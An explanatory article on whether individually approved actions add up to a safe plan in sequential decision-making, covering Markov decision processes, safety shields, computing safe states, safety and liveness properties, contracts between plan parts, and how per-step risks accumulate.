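# Whether safe actions add up to a safe plan in sequential decision-making

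## What it means for an action, and for a plan, to be safe

Sequential decision-making is the study of agents that act repeatedly, where each action changes the situation for the next. Examples include a delivery drone and a software assistant that sends email and moves money. Many methods for keeping these agents safe use a component that considers one proposed action at a time, given the current situation, and either allows or blocks it. But the people who deploy the agent care about the safety of the whole run. A run made entirely of approved actions is provably safe under some conditions, but under others it is far more dangerous than anyone agreed to.

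### States, actions and plans

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* about components that block unsafe actions, describes a drone carrying a package across a town divided into grid cells. The drone's *state* is the description of the situation used to judge its next action, here the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are to fly north, east, south or west. A southwest wind makes the outcome uncertain. Flying north from cell 4A takes the drone to 4B with probability *p* and to 5B with probability 1 − *p*. Cells 5A and 5B each contain a building, so they are *unsafe states*, meaning states that are themselves a harm.

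States, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means the model assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the drone got there. If gusts came in spells of several minutes, the drone's cell and action would not be enough to determine the probabilities, and the modeller would have to add the recent wind to the state.

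A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it uses only the current state, while Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, allow it to use the entire history so far. The choice matters because a drone whose policy uses only its current cell cannot follow the rule "take the risky shortcut at most once".

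A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a policy that generates one. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that occurs when the agent carries out the plan. One plan can have many trajectories. For example, a drone that starts in 2A and flies north twice ends up in 2C on a calm day, but in 3C if a gust hits it on the second move.

### Four claims that share one word

Someone who calls an action safe may be making any of these claims:

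- The action causes no harm now.
- It leaves a way to avoid harm later.
- It keeps the probability of later harm below a limit.
- The whole plan stays below a limit.

The drone example shows how the first two differ. Flying east from cell 3A takes the drone to 4A or, with a gust, to 4B. Neither cell contains a building, so the move causes no harm. But from 4A the drone can only fly east, straight at the buildings, or north, where the wind may carry it into 5B. Neither move rules out a collision. If we require safety in every wind, 4A is a *dead end*, a state that is not yet harmful but from which harm can no longer be avoided.

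Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. It has to slow down long before the edge, at a point where there is nothing abnormal to detect. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. It also changes where one should look for the mistake after an accident. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, use the word *fault* for an action that can take the agent from a *safe state*, one from which some policy avoids every harm, to a state from which no policy can guarantee that. The fault may come many steps before the crash. (They call every state of the latter kind "unsafe", dead ends included, and reserve "fail state" for the harm itself, so the word needs care when one moves between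 papers.)

An action may count as safe because some policy could avoid harm afterward, but that policy may not be the one in control. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) studies robots controlled by a fixed neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It defines a "safe dead end" as a move that passes the local safety check but leaves this network no chance of finishing the task safely, even if a different controller could. The definition counts unfinished tasks as well as harm, so a robot that is stuck but harmless is also in a dead end. In one simulated episode, a search for an apple, judging by harm alone would favor a method that didn't finish the task. That method considered only the safety margin of the next move and ended early with a safety cost of 3. The unaided network failed with a cost of 23. The paper's own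 method, which also scores the options each move leaves open, reached the apple with a cost of 11.

Probability brings in the third claim. Suppose the chance of a gust is 5%, the figure in the drone article's own simulations, and suppose the drone can always get clear from 4B. Then flying north from 4A carries a 5% risk. A check that demands certainty refuses it, while a check with a 5% limit lets it pass. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, state the test for an action *a* in state *s* in a form equivalent to this:

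$$\min_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{unsafe state within } n \text{ further steps} \mid s, a)\ \le\ \lambda$$

Here π ranges over policies, *n* is how far ahead the check looks and λ is the limit. The important symbol is the minimum. The test asks how low the risk could be if the agent behaved as safely as possible from then on. A claim about the whole plan has no such minimum in it. Heck and colleagues call a policy π safe if

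$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{unsafe state at any point} \mid s_0)\ \le\ \lambda$$

where *s*₀ is the starting state and π is the policy the agent really follows. If the check is supposed to work whatever the policy, this has to hold even for the most dangerous policy that the check lets through. So the action test takes the best case over futures, and the *whole-plan guarantee* (a statement about everything that can happen from the first action to the last) takes the worst.

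A thought experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how individually approved actions can form an unsafe plan. An agent has four steps and two actions, A, which is harmless, and B, which is risky. The probability of harm over the four steps must stay at or below 10%, and any policy that takes B at most once meets this requirement. A check that counts only risk from the current step onward allows B at the first step, because the agent can take A at every remaining step and stay within the limit. It allows B at each later step for the same reason. If B has, say, a 10% chance of causing harm each time, an agent that takes it at all four steps comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, even though the check approved every action.

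One could instead have the check remember earlier uses of B and refuse a second one, or forbid B altogether. The article argues for the forward-looking check, partly because a check with a memory penalises the agent for risks it has already survived. A drone that has made it past the buildings is indeed in no further danger from them. But the requirement was a limit on the whole run as judged from the start, so the first use of B still counts. The article acknowledges this drawback. An operator who adopts the forward-looking check can claim the 10% limit for each decision, but not for the whole run.

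Limits on a whole plan can measure different things. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, some of which can classify the same plan differently. One caps the probability that the trajectory ever enters an unsafe state, and another caps the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If a plan has a 1% chance of straying into a no-fly zone and staying there for ten steps, the probability is 0.01 and the expected number of steps is 0.1. The expected number is never smaller than the probability, so capping it is a cautious substitute when the probability is hard to compute. Other constraints apply to each time step separately, and a plan can satisfy an expected-cost limit at every step while the total keeps growing.

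### Safety properties and bad prefixes

All of this takes for granted that harm is a place, a cell with a building in it. Many rules do not have that form. Computer scientists have a more general definition, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, worked out for computer programs. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops just repeats its last state forever) and a *property* as a set of runs, the ones that comply. A property *P* is a *safety property* if every run σ that breaks it does so irremediably at some identifiable point:

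$$\sigma \notin P\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

The symbol σᵢ stands for the first *i* states of the run, and β for any continuation. Once those *i* states have occurred, no continuation can make the run safe, so they are called a *bad prefix*.

"Never hit a building" is a safety property, and its bad prefixes end in a crash. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast two other safety properties. A single reading can show a violation of "the water tank never falls below one litre", but detecting a violation of "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" takes a sequence of readings, because a closed valve is normal unless it closed too soon. A deadline such as "the drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, because any half hour without an arrival is a bad prefix.

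Without a deadline, the rule becomes "the drone eventually arrives", which has no bad prefix because the drone might still arrive however long it has been circling. Alpern and Schneider call this a *liveness property*, meaning that any finite stretch of behaviour can still be continued into a run that complies. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that a finite observation can confirm properties of the "eventually" kind, as an arrival does here. Nothing the drone does in finite time refutes the rule unless the model contains a state, such as a wreck or an empty battery, that makes arrival impossible.

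Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "deliver the package without a collision" splits into "never collide" and "eventually arrive". The split matters for anything that can only stop actions, because keeping a drone on the ground prevents collisions but also prevents delivery. Which rules a check on actions can enforce depends largely on whether violations have bad prefixes.

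### Why check actions and not plans

It is often impossible to avoid these gaps by verifying the plan itself, because computing the risk of a whole plan requires the policy. The policy may be a neural network that is still learning, or another company's product.

A *local check*, a test that approves or refuses one action when the agent proposes it, avoids the problem. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides such a system into a fallback policy that keeps the system in a safe region, a monitor that judges the proposed action, and a rule for overriding it. None of these parts depends on how the agent chose the action, so an engineer can replace the agent's policy and keep the check. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly argue that their method needs only mild assumptions about the learning algorithm's inputs and outputs, and hardly any about its inner workings.

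The check can also be fast. In the drone example, the slow computation happens before take-off, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps ahead, and the model can leave out anything irrelevant to collisions, such as the temperature or the destination. During the flight, the check only looks up the answer. Speed and timing matter most when an action cannot be undone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user, and checking a transfer is of little use after the money has gone.

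A check that ignores the agent's policy can't give a stronger guarantee when that policy is cautious. Any guarantee about whole plans has to hold for an agent that takes every risk the check allows, even when the operator knows that the real agent is much more careful.

### What the step from actions to plans depends on

Whether approved actions make a safe plan depends on what the state records, what the safety measure predicts, and how chance enters.

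Ray's assistant has a daily cap on the total it may send to any one recipient. If the state includes only the proposed transfer, fifty small payments can each pass the check but together exceed the cap. If the state also includes the running total, the check catches the payment that would exceed the cap. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes the same problem with a car's average speed over a stretch of road, and addresses it by labelling trajectories instead of single states. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) includes a counter in the state that goes up whenever a robot performs a dangerous action under dangerous conditions. A plan is safe only if it reaches its goal with the counter at or below a maximum, which is zero in the study's benchmark, so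 one such action makes the plan unsafe. Adding the right record to the state can make it possible to check a rule about history from the current state alone, but someone has to know in advance which part of the history will matter.

A *safety measure*, the number or label that the check computes from the state, can also cover too few future steps. The distance to the nearest building describes only the present. The label "safe state" means that the agent can stay safe for as long as it keeps choosing well. A minimal risk over the next twenty steps falls between these two, and it does not directly measure the risk at step twenty-one. Scarbro and colleagues therefore distinguish the lookahead, which is the number of steps the check looks ahead, from the number of steps the agent will take. Their general bound on the risk of a whole run includes the length of the run but not the lookahead, which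 they find somewhat counterintuitive.

When outcomes depend on chance, a check can require each action to be safe under every possible outcome. Each approved action then leads from one safe state to another, so no risk accumulates. Heck and colleagues confirm that in this case the simple local rule guarantees safety for the entire run. If the check instead tolerates a small probability of harm, each approved action can add a little risk. A check that operates during the run can't determine whether the total is too high, because a probability limit covers all the ways the run could have gone and the check has access only to the one that happened. For example, if the limit allows a one-in-ten chance of a crash, a drone may crash even though its plan met the limit.

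## Why checking each action is enough when safe states are known exactly

Checking each action can guarantee that a whole run is safe if the check tolerates no risk and the safe states are known exactly. A state is safe if some policy can avoid harm from there whatever happens. The check needs only to allow an action if every state it could lead to is safe, and refuse it otherwise.

### The induction

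Suppose the agent starts in a safe state and takes only actions that the check allows. Every possible outcome of an allowed action is a safe state, so if the agent is in a safe state after *k* steps, it is also in one after *k* + 1 steps. By induction, it is in a safe state after any number of steps. No safe state is itself harmful, so the agent never reaches a harmful state.

An agent that starts in a safe state and follows the check never reaches a *stuck state*, one in which the check allows no action. Otherwise the check would be worth little, because an agent such as a drone in mid-air can't simply do nothing. From any safe state, some policy is certain to avoid harm. If that policy's first action could lead to an unsafe state, no policy could guarantee avoiding harm from there, so the original policy wouldn't be certain to avoid harm either. Every outcome of the first action must therefore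 be a safe state, which means the check allows that action.

When the safe states are known exactly, the check can judge each action by its best possible future without putting the agent at risk. Every allowed action leaves the agent a way to stay safe, so whichever one it chooses, it will have an allowed action at the next step too.

The argument does not use probabilities. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as one with a one-in-two chance, so the engineer needs a list of the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The drawback is that a single remote possibility can rule out a useful action.

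### Computing the safe states

The safe states can be found by elimination. Start with a list of all states that are not themselves harms. Delete every state that has no action whose outcomes are all still on the list. Each deletion may take away another state's last good action, so go through the list again, and stop when a pass deletes nothing. If *W*₀ is the starting list, each pass computes

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its outcomes in } W_i \,\}$$

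With finitely many states the procedure must stop, because every pass except the last deletes at least one.

The remaining states are exactly the safe ones. Each has an action that is certain to keep the agent among them, so a policy that always picks such an action avoids harm forever. No policy can guarantee this from a deleted state. In a state deleted in the first pass, every action may lead directly to harm. In a state deleted in the second pass, every action may lead to harm or to a state deleted in the first, and so on. If a state is deleted in the seventh pass, bad luck can bring harm within seven steps, whatever the agent does.

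In the drone example, the first pass deletes the dead end 4A. This rules out flying east from 3A, since the drone could end up in 4A. The drone can still fly north from 3A, so 3A stays on the list as long as the drone can get clear from 3B and 4B. If the wind were strong enough everywhere, the procedure would delete every cell, which would show that no policy can guarantee safety. The operator would then have to accept some risk or buy a better drone.

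### A car and a wall

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs *v*²/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. If a wall is 30 m ahead, a car travelling at 10 m/s can stop with 20 m to spare. At 20 m/s it needs 40 m, so it is in a dead end, although it hasn't hit anything yet. Even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

Now suppose that a one-step look-ahead check runs once a second and approves any action that doesn't bring the car to the wall within the next second. The car at 20 m/s will cover 17.5 m if it brakes, 20 m if it holds its speed and 22.5 m if it accelerates at 5 m/s². The wall is 30 m away, so the check approves all three actions. Even if the car brakes, a second later it is 12.5 m from the wall and moving at 15 m/s, and another second of full braking takes it exactly to the wall. The check now refuses every action, but the car will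 hit the wall whichever one it takes.

The mistake was an earlier acceleration that took the car out of the safe states. One second before, the car might have been 47.5 m from the wall at 15 m/s, which was a safe state because it needed 22.5 m to stop. It then accelerated to 20 m/s while covering 17.5 m, which left it 30 m from the wall. The one-step check allowed this because the car was still short of the wall at the end of the step.

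Looking further ahead helps, but the look-ahead has to cover the car's whole stopping time, which is four seconds from 20 m/s and longer for a faster car. A check that uses the exact safe states doesn't need this longer look-ahead. A state is safe if the distance to the wall is at least *v*²/10 (touching the wall at zero speed doesn't count as a crash), so this one comparison shows whether the car can avoid ever crashing.

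If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 30 m from the wall, accelerating for a second would leave it 17.5 m away at a speed that needs 22.5 m to stop, so that action fails the check. Holding speed for a second passes twice, which brings the car to 10 m from the wall. Only full braking passes from there, and the car stops right at the wall. An engineer would add a margin, but the check forces the car to brake only at the last moment when braking still works. Distance alone is a poor measure of safety, since a car 30 m from a wall may be safe or certain to crash, depending on its speed.

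### The classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues built this check into a component for learning agents, which they called a *shield*. To construct it, an algorithm builds a game from a safety rule written in a formal logic and a coarse model of what the environment can do. The environment moves first by choosing what the agent observes, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. A state is safe if the agent can win from it whatever the environment does, and the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game in safe states.

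Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre per second flows out, and between one and two litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states, each combining the water level with the valve's recent history. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres while nothing flows out. This limit is derived by planning ahead, like the car's 10 m braking point, rather than written into the rule by hand.

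The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or check the action the agent chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method works even with an agent that has finished learning and takes no account of the shield. But an agent trained with this kind of shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself, so the operator has to keep the shield in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove, by the induction above, that the shield enforces the rule and always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. If the shield blocks an action, then in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

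Heck and colleagues restate these results as properties of policies. When the limit on the probability of harm is zero, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. A shield is *permissive* to the extent that it leaves safe behaviour alone, so this one is maximally permissive. If the shield blocks an action that a policy has some chance of taking, that action has a possible outcome from which no policy can guarantee avoiding harm. The original policy therefore had some chance of causing harm and didn't meet the zero-risk requirement.

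Safety mechanisms rarely avoid this kind of loss, and the result holds only when the limit is zero. A zero limit requires every possible course of events to be free of harm, so the shield can check the one that occurs without information about what the agent would have done in the others. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can provide both guarantees in every model when the limit is above zero.

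A maximally permissive shield may still block most actions, as Heck and colleagues point out, since even a tiny probability of eventual harm is enough to block an action. If every route across town carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, the shield keeps the drone on the ground. It is still maximally permissive because none of the blocked plans was risk-free. Both guarantees depend on the model, so they no longer hold if the environment does something the model rules out.

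### Deciding whether one state is safe

Elimination works for models of a small town or a water tank, but a model with 80 variables that can each take 70 values has about 10¹⁴⁷ states, too many for any computer to list. Recent methods are therefore designed to determine whether a particular state is safe while exploring as few others as possible.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, test policies that a neural network has learned for mistakes. They first search for a run that ends in harm, then determine in which states along the run harm was still avoidable, and finally identify the faults. The last step is needed because harm can be avoidable in many states where the policy made no mistake. For example, if a car accelerates towards a wall, harm was also avoidable when it turned a corner 27 steps earlier, but turning the corner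 wasn't the mistake.

TarjanSafe, the most successful of the proposed algorithms, is a depth-first search. It tries an action, follows each possible outcome, and backs up to try another action when it reaches a harmful state or a known dead end. If an outcome leads back to a state that the search is still exploring, the algorithm provisionally accepts it, because an agent that can circle forever without harm is safe. In the experiments, TarjanSafe often found a safe policy very quickly. On the hardest cases, though, an established algorithm for Markov decision processes was better at proving that no safe policy existed.

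Schmalz and Jain found that TarjanSafe may explore the same state repeatedly, because it confirms that a state is safe only after it has explored the whole group of states that can reach one another. They construct a model in which nothing harmful can happen. Each layer has two states, every action may lead to either state in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. With 30 layers, the model has 62 states but more than a billion paths, and TarjanSafe follows them all.

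An alternative is to run the elimination efficiently by working outward from the harms, marking a state once all its actions may lead to marked states. Schmalz and Jain call this Prop-U. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model, which is about as fast as one could hope for. But it must first list the harms, and realistic models have exponentially many.

Their own algorithm, iPI (for "improved policy iteration"), starts from a guess at a safe policy and explores the states that policy can reach. When it finds a state where every action may lead to harm or to a marked state, it marks that state too and switches to other actions in earlier states. It repeats this until a pass meets no marked state, which proves the starting state safe, or until it marks the starting state. One pass is not always enough because, in a model with loops, a state can look acceptable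 early in a pass and turn out to be a dead end later. But every failed pass marks at least one new state, so the number of passes can't exceed the number of states.

In the table, *n* is the number of states, *m* is the number of actions (counted separately for each state), and *b* is the largest number of outcomes any action can have. The best case assumes that a safe policy exists.

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case | Result in the experiments |
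|---|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | Number of harmful states | *bm* | Ran out of memory |
| TarjanSafe | Number of states the smallest safe policy can reach | At least 2ᵐ | Fast on the older test problems, very slow on safe states in Flappy Bird |
| iPI | Number of states the smallest safe policy can reach | *bmn* | Solved almost all problems within a second |

The test problems included moving blocks, delivering packages and balancing a pendulum, with up to 80 integer variables. iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast on these. Schmalz and Jain added a problem modelled on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to circle through a course of obstacles forever. iPI scaled exponentially better at proving states safe in this problem. The two algorithms performed alike on unsafe states, because an algorithm can prove a state unsafe long before it has covered every path.

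Schmalz and Jain attribute the short running times to features of the problems, in which safe policies often consist of a short loop and the reasons a state is unsafe tend to lie close to it. The times therefore don't show that safety is easy to decide in general. Both papers use the algorithms to examine policies during testing. A check during the run could determine whether every outcome of a proposed action is safe, but a second per state would be far too slow for the car in front of the wall.

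### Contracts between the parts of a plan

A large plan usually consists of parts that someone has verified separately, such as "drive to the junction" and "turn left". Computer scientists reason about such parts with *contracts*, an idea that goes back to Tony Hoare's work on programs in 1969. A contract {*P*} *A* {*Q*} states that if the *precondition* *P* holds when part *A* starts, the *postcondition* *Q* holds when it ends. For safety, the contract must also promise that no harm occurs in between. Two parts then fit together if the first one's postcondition implies the second one's precondition:

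$$\{P_1\}\,A\,\{Q_1\},\quad \{P_2\}\,B\,\{Q_2\},\quad Q_1 \Rightarrow P_2 \quad\text{give}\quad \{P_1\}\,A;B\,\{Q_2\}$$

By induction, this extends to any number of parts. The rule for single actions is the special case where every precondition and postcondition is "the agent is in a safe state".

It is easy to forget to check that the first part's guarantee implies the second part's assumption. Suppose one verified part brings the car to a point 30 m from the wall at no more than 20 m/s, and another stops the car before the wall if it starts 30 m away at no more than 17 m/s. Both contracts are correct, but a car that runs one part after the other can crash because it may enter the second part faster than 17 m/s.

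#### Verified robot programs

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) tests short robot programs written by a language model against safety rules, using a model checker, which examines every possible run of a program. One rule forbids a robot from driving in the step after it observes a pedestrian. A program for turning right failed because it stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again, even though a second pedestrian might have arrived. In terms of contracts, driving has the precondition "no pedestrian", which stopping doesn't establish.

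According to the paper's abstract, a plan composed of verified plans also satisfies the safety rules. The theorem behind this has a condition on each join between two plans. If a history hasn't yet broken the rule, adding the last step of the first plan and the first step of the second must not break it either. By the theorem, the composed plan is safe if every join meets this condition.

The conclusion is right for the paper's examples. A rule such as "no driving in the step after a pedestrian appears" involves at most two neighbouring steps, so any violation lies inside the first plan, inside the second, or at the join between them, and the verification covers all three.

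The theorem fails for rules with a longer memory, such as "never send a message after reading a secret file". Suppose the first plan reads the file and then waits for a step, and the second waits for a step and then sends a message. Each plan obeys the rule by itself, since the first never sends and the second never reads. The plans join at two waiting steps, which can't break the rule when added to a history that obeys it. The theorem's conditions therefore hold, but the composed plan reads the secret file and then sends a message.

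The gap in the proof is the claim that the second plan can't contribute a violation because it is safe by itself. The model checker verified the second plan from a fresh start, but in the composed plan it starts after the first plan has run. Its real precondition is "no secret has been read", which the first plan's postcondition contradicts. The theorem holds if such preconditions are explicit and tested before the second plan starts, which requires a state that records whether the agent has read a secret.

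Yang and colleagues also ran a plan composed of verified pieces, such as going straight and turning left, on an outdoor robot, and the robot followed the pedestrian rule throughout. One would expect this with a rule about neighbouring steps, so the result doesn't test the general claim.

#### Tool calls with contracts

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to language models that call outside tools, such as a search engine or a file system. The system keeps a record of facts that it treats as established. Each tool has a precondition on this record and a postcondition on the result. When the model is about to call a tool, ToolGate goes through a short list of candidates and runs the first one whose precondition holds. It then checks the result against the postcondition. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to the record. If not, ToolGate discards the result, leaves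 the record unchanged and tries the next candidate.

ToolGate tests each precondition against the current record just before the call, so nobody has to prove in advance that one tool's postcondition implies the next tool's precondition. It can still reach a state where no candidate tool qualifies, in which case it reports failure and stops. Stopping is harmless during a web search, but it can be harmful when an assistant has moved only half of a user's files.

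The paper sketches a proof, again by induction, that every run is safe. If the record satisfies some condition at the start and every accepted update preserves that condition, the record satisfies it after any number of calls. This is correct, but it applies only to the record, not to what the tools do outside it. The paper calls a step safe if any result that ToolGate accepts satisfies the postcondition and enters the record as specified. Since ToolGate accepts only results that satisfy the postcondition, its steps are safe in this sense almost by definition, regardless of what the tool has done to anyone's files or money.

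This matters in practice because the tool runs before ToolGate tests its postcondition. In one of the paper's examples, a weather service leaves the humidity out of its reply, so ToolGate rejects the reply and calls a second weather service, which is sensible. But if a payment service made a payment and left a required field out of its confirmation, the same procedure would discard the confirmation and pay again through a second service.

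Checks often reject a call only after the tool has run. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks that involve real tool servers, preconditions stopped 17.6% of attempted calls and postconditions rejected another 11.8%. More than half of the postcondition rejections were for empty results, which usually do no harm.

The contracts help the model complete tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of tasks across three areas of the benchmark, compared with 51.5% for the best competing method. The figure fell to 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either. Postconditions thus contribute more than preconditions to task completion, but these figures don't measure how much harm the contracts prevent.

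Preconditions matter more than postconditions for preventing harm. A postcondition can keep a bad result out of the record and stop the agent from building on it, but it can't reverse a payment that has already been made. If a tool changes the world, its precondition has to ensure that every result the tool could produce leaves the world in a safe state, including results that the postcondition would reject.

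## How small risks per action add up over a plan

A check that allows no risk may keep a drone on the ground, so engineers usually accept a small probability of harm for each action, say 1%. The induction showing that a zero-risk agent stays safe then no longer holds, because each approved action may lead to an unsafe state. A long plan has many chances for this to happen.

### Two bounds on the total

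Suppose a plan has *N* steps and the probability of harm at each step is at most λ. If *H*ᵢ is the event that harm occurs at step *i*, then

$$\Pr(H_1 \text{ or } H_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } H_N)\ \le\ \Pr(H_1)+\Pr(H_2)+\dots+\Pr(H_N)\ \le\ N\lambda$$

This is the *union bound*. If we carry out the plan a million times, count the runs with harm at each step, and add up those counts, every harmful run is counted at least once, and a run with harm at several steps is counted several times. The sum is therefore never less than the number of harmful runs, though it can be greater.

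The *product bound* comes from looking at survival instead. To get through the plan, the agent must survive the first step, then the second, and so on. If its chance of surviving each step is at least 1 − λ whatever happened earlier, its chance of surviving all of them is at least (1 − λ)ᴺ. So

$$\Pr(\text{harm within } N \text{ steps})\ \le\ 1-(1-\lambda)^N$$

The two bounds nearly agree when *N*λ is small. With a 1% risk per step over 100 steps, though, the union bound is 100%, which is uninformative, while the product bound is 63%. The table gives the product bound for other cases.

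| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Limiting the total risk of a 100-step plan to 1% requires a limit of about 0.01% per step. The product bound gives almost the same limit, 0.01005%. A limit this low is much harder to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an accident, while showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

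The 63% is an upper bound, which an agent reaches only by taking the full 1% risk at every step. A drone that spends most of its flight over empty fields will stay far below it. But an operator who knows only that the check approved every action can't guarantee a lower risk.

If the run has no end, the product bound approaches 100% for any fixed λ above zero. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason to judge probabilistic safety over a limited number of steps, such as the mission length or the expected battery life.

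### What correlation changes

Neither the union bound nor the product bound requires the steps to be independent, but "1% per step" means something different in each. In the union bound, it is the probability of harm at that step as judged before the plan starts, while in the product bound, which multiplies the survival chances, it is the probability given everything that has happened before that step.

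A drone has to cross 100 cells, each with a 1% risk of a crash as judged from the ground. If the dangers are independent, the total risk is 63%. If instead exactly one cell, nobody knows which, contains a downdraft that would crash the drone, each cell still has a 1% risk as judged from the ground, but a drone that tries to cross them all is certain to crash. The union bound holds, since it is 100%, but the product bound doesn't apply. After 50 safe cells, the risk in the next one has risen to 2%, and after 99 safe cells, the drone is certain to crash in the last one.

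Correlation can also lower the total. Suppose one day in ten is windy, and each cell has a 10% risk on a windy day and none on a calm day. The average risk is again 1% per cell, but the risk for the whole flight is only about 10%, because crashes happen only on windy days. The total would be lowest, at 1%, if harm at one step always came with harm at every other step. For example, one altimeter in a hundred might be faulty and make the drone fly illegally low over every cell.

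In a Markov decision process, the product bound doesn't require assuming independence. The current state and action determine the probability of harm, so a limit that holds in every state also holds after every history. This is true only if the state includes everything that affects the probability of harm. If the drone's state leaves out the weather, and the safety check therefore uses the 1% average, every move will pass the check even on a windy day when a crash is almost certain.

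### One threshold for every action

These bounds treat the risk at each step as given. A real shield usually computes an action's *best-case risk*, the probability of harm within the next *n* steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A shield with an *absolute threshold* allows an action if its best-case risk is at most λ, where λ is the same in every state.

Scarbro and colleagues prove that the product bound holds for such a shield. Whatever policy the agent follows among the allowed actions, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within *N* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ. The theorem assumes that the shield allows at least one action in the starting state and that the agent can never reach a stuck state. It also assumes a correct model and an agent that always identifies its state correctly. (The same paper studies agents that misread their state, but the theorem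 doesn't cover them.)

The proof tracks the probability that the agent is in a state where the shield allows at least one action. This probability starts at 1. An allowed action gives the agent at least a 1 − λ chance of avoiding harm over the next *n* steps, if it then acts as safely as it can. Later actions can't undo landing in an unsafe state, so the allowed action must lead to a safe state with probability at least 1 − λ. Because there are no stuck states, the shield allows at least one action in every safe state. Each step therefore multiplies the probability by at least 1 − λ, so after *N* steps it is at least (1 − λ)ᴺ. The argument holds even if the agent changes its policy at every step.

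The bound doesn't depend on the look-ahead *n*, and Scarbro and colleagues use a model with one safe and one unsafe state to show why a longer look-ahead need not help. In the safe state, one action is harmless and the other leads to the unsafe state with probability λ, much like actions A and B in the earlier four-step example. The best-case risk of the risky action is λ for every look-ahead, so the shield allows it at every step, and an agent that always takes it reaches the unsafe state with probability exactly 1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ.

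So no bound that depends only on λ and *N* can be better. A longer look-ahead does not help in general, because its forecast assumes the agent is careful from the next step onward, and the risk adds up when the agent never becomes careful. In a particular system, it may still make the agent safer, for instance by revealing a dead end in time to avoid it.

### Stuck states

A shield that tolerates no risk and is built from the exact set of safe states never leaves an agent stuck. With an absolute threshold λ above zero, an agent can get stuck even if the shield's probabilities are perfect, because the best-case risk is an average over outcomes. Suppose λ is 5%, and an action leads nine times out of ten to a perfectly safe state and one time in ten to a state where even the best policy leads to harm half the time. The action's best-case risk is 10% of 50%, or 5%, so the shield allows it. One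 time in ten, the agent then reaches a state where every action has a risk of at least 50%, and the shield blocks them all. This can't happen when λ is zero, because an average risk is zero only if every outcome has zero risk.

A short look-ahead can also cause the problem, as it did for the car that accelerated towards a wall because it checked only one second ahead. Scarbro and colleagues construct a model in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, so there is no general bound on how often agents get stuck. In that model, either a longer look-ahead or a different λ would make the stuck states unreachable, so it is worth calculating before deployment how often a given system will get stuck.

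The effect of a stuck state on the guarantee depends on what happens next. Scarbro and colleagues suggest ending autonomous control in that state, which is reasonable for systems that can abort or hand over to a person. If stopping is harmless, the product bound still holds, because an agent that has stopped adds no further risk. A warehouse robot can often stop harmlessly, but a car that can no longer brake in time cannot.

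Another option is to fall back on the least risky actions. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an absolute threshold as long as some action passes it. When none does, their shield allows any action whose risk is within a margin κ of the safest one. The agent always has an allowed action, but, as they point out, it may reach states where the original guarantee doesn't hold. Their shield also doesn't count the risk the agent took on the way to its current state, which keeps the computation manageable.

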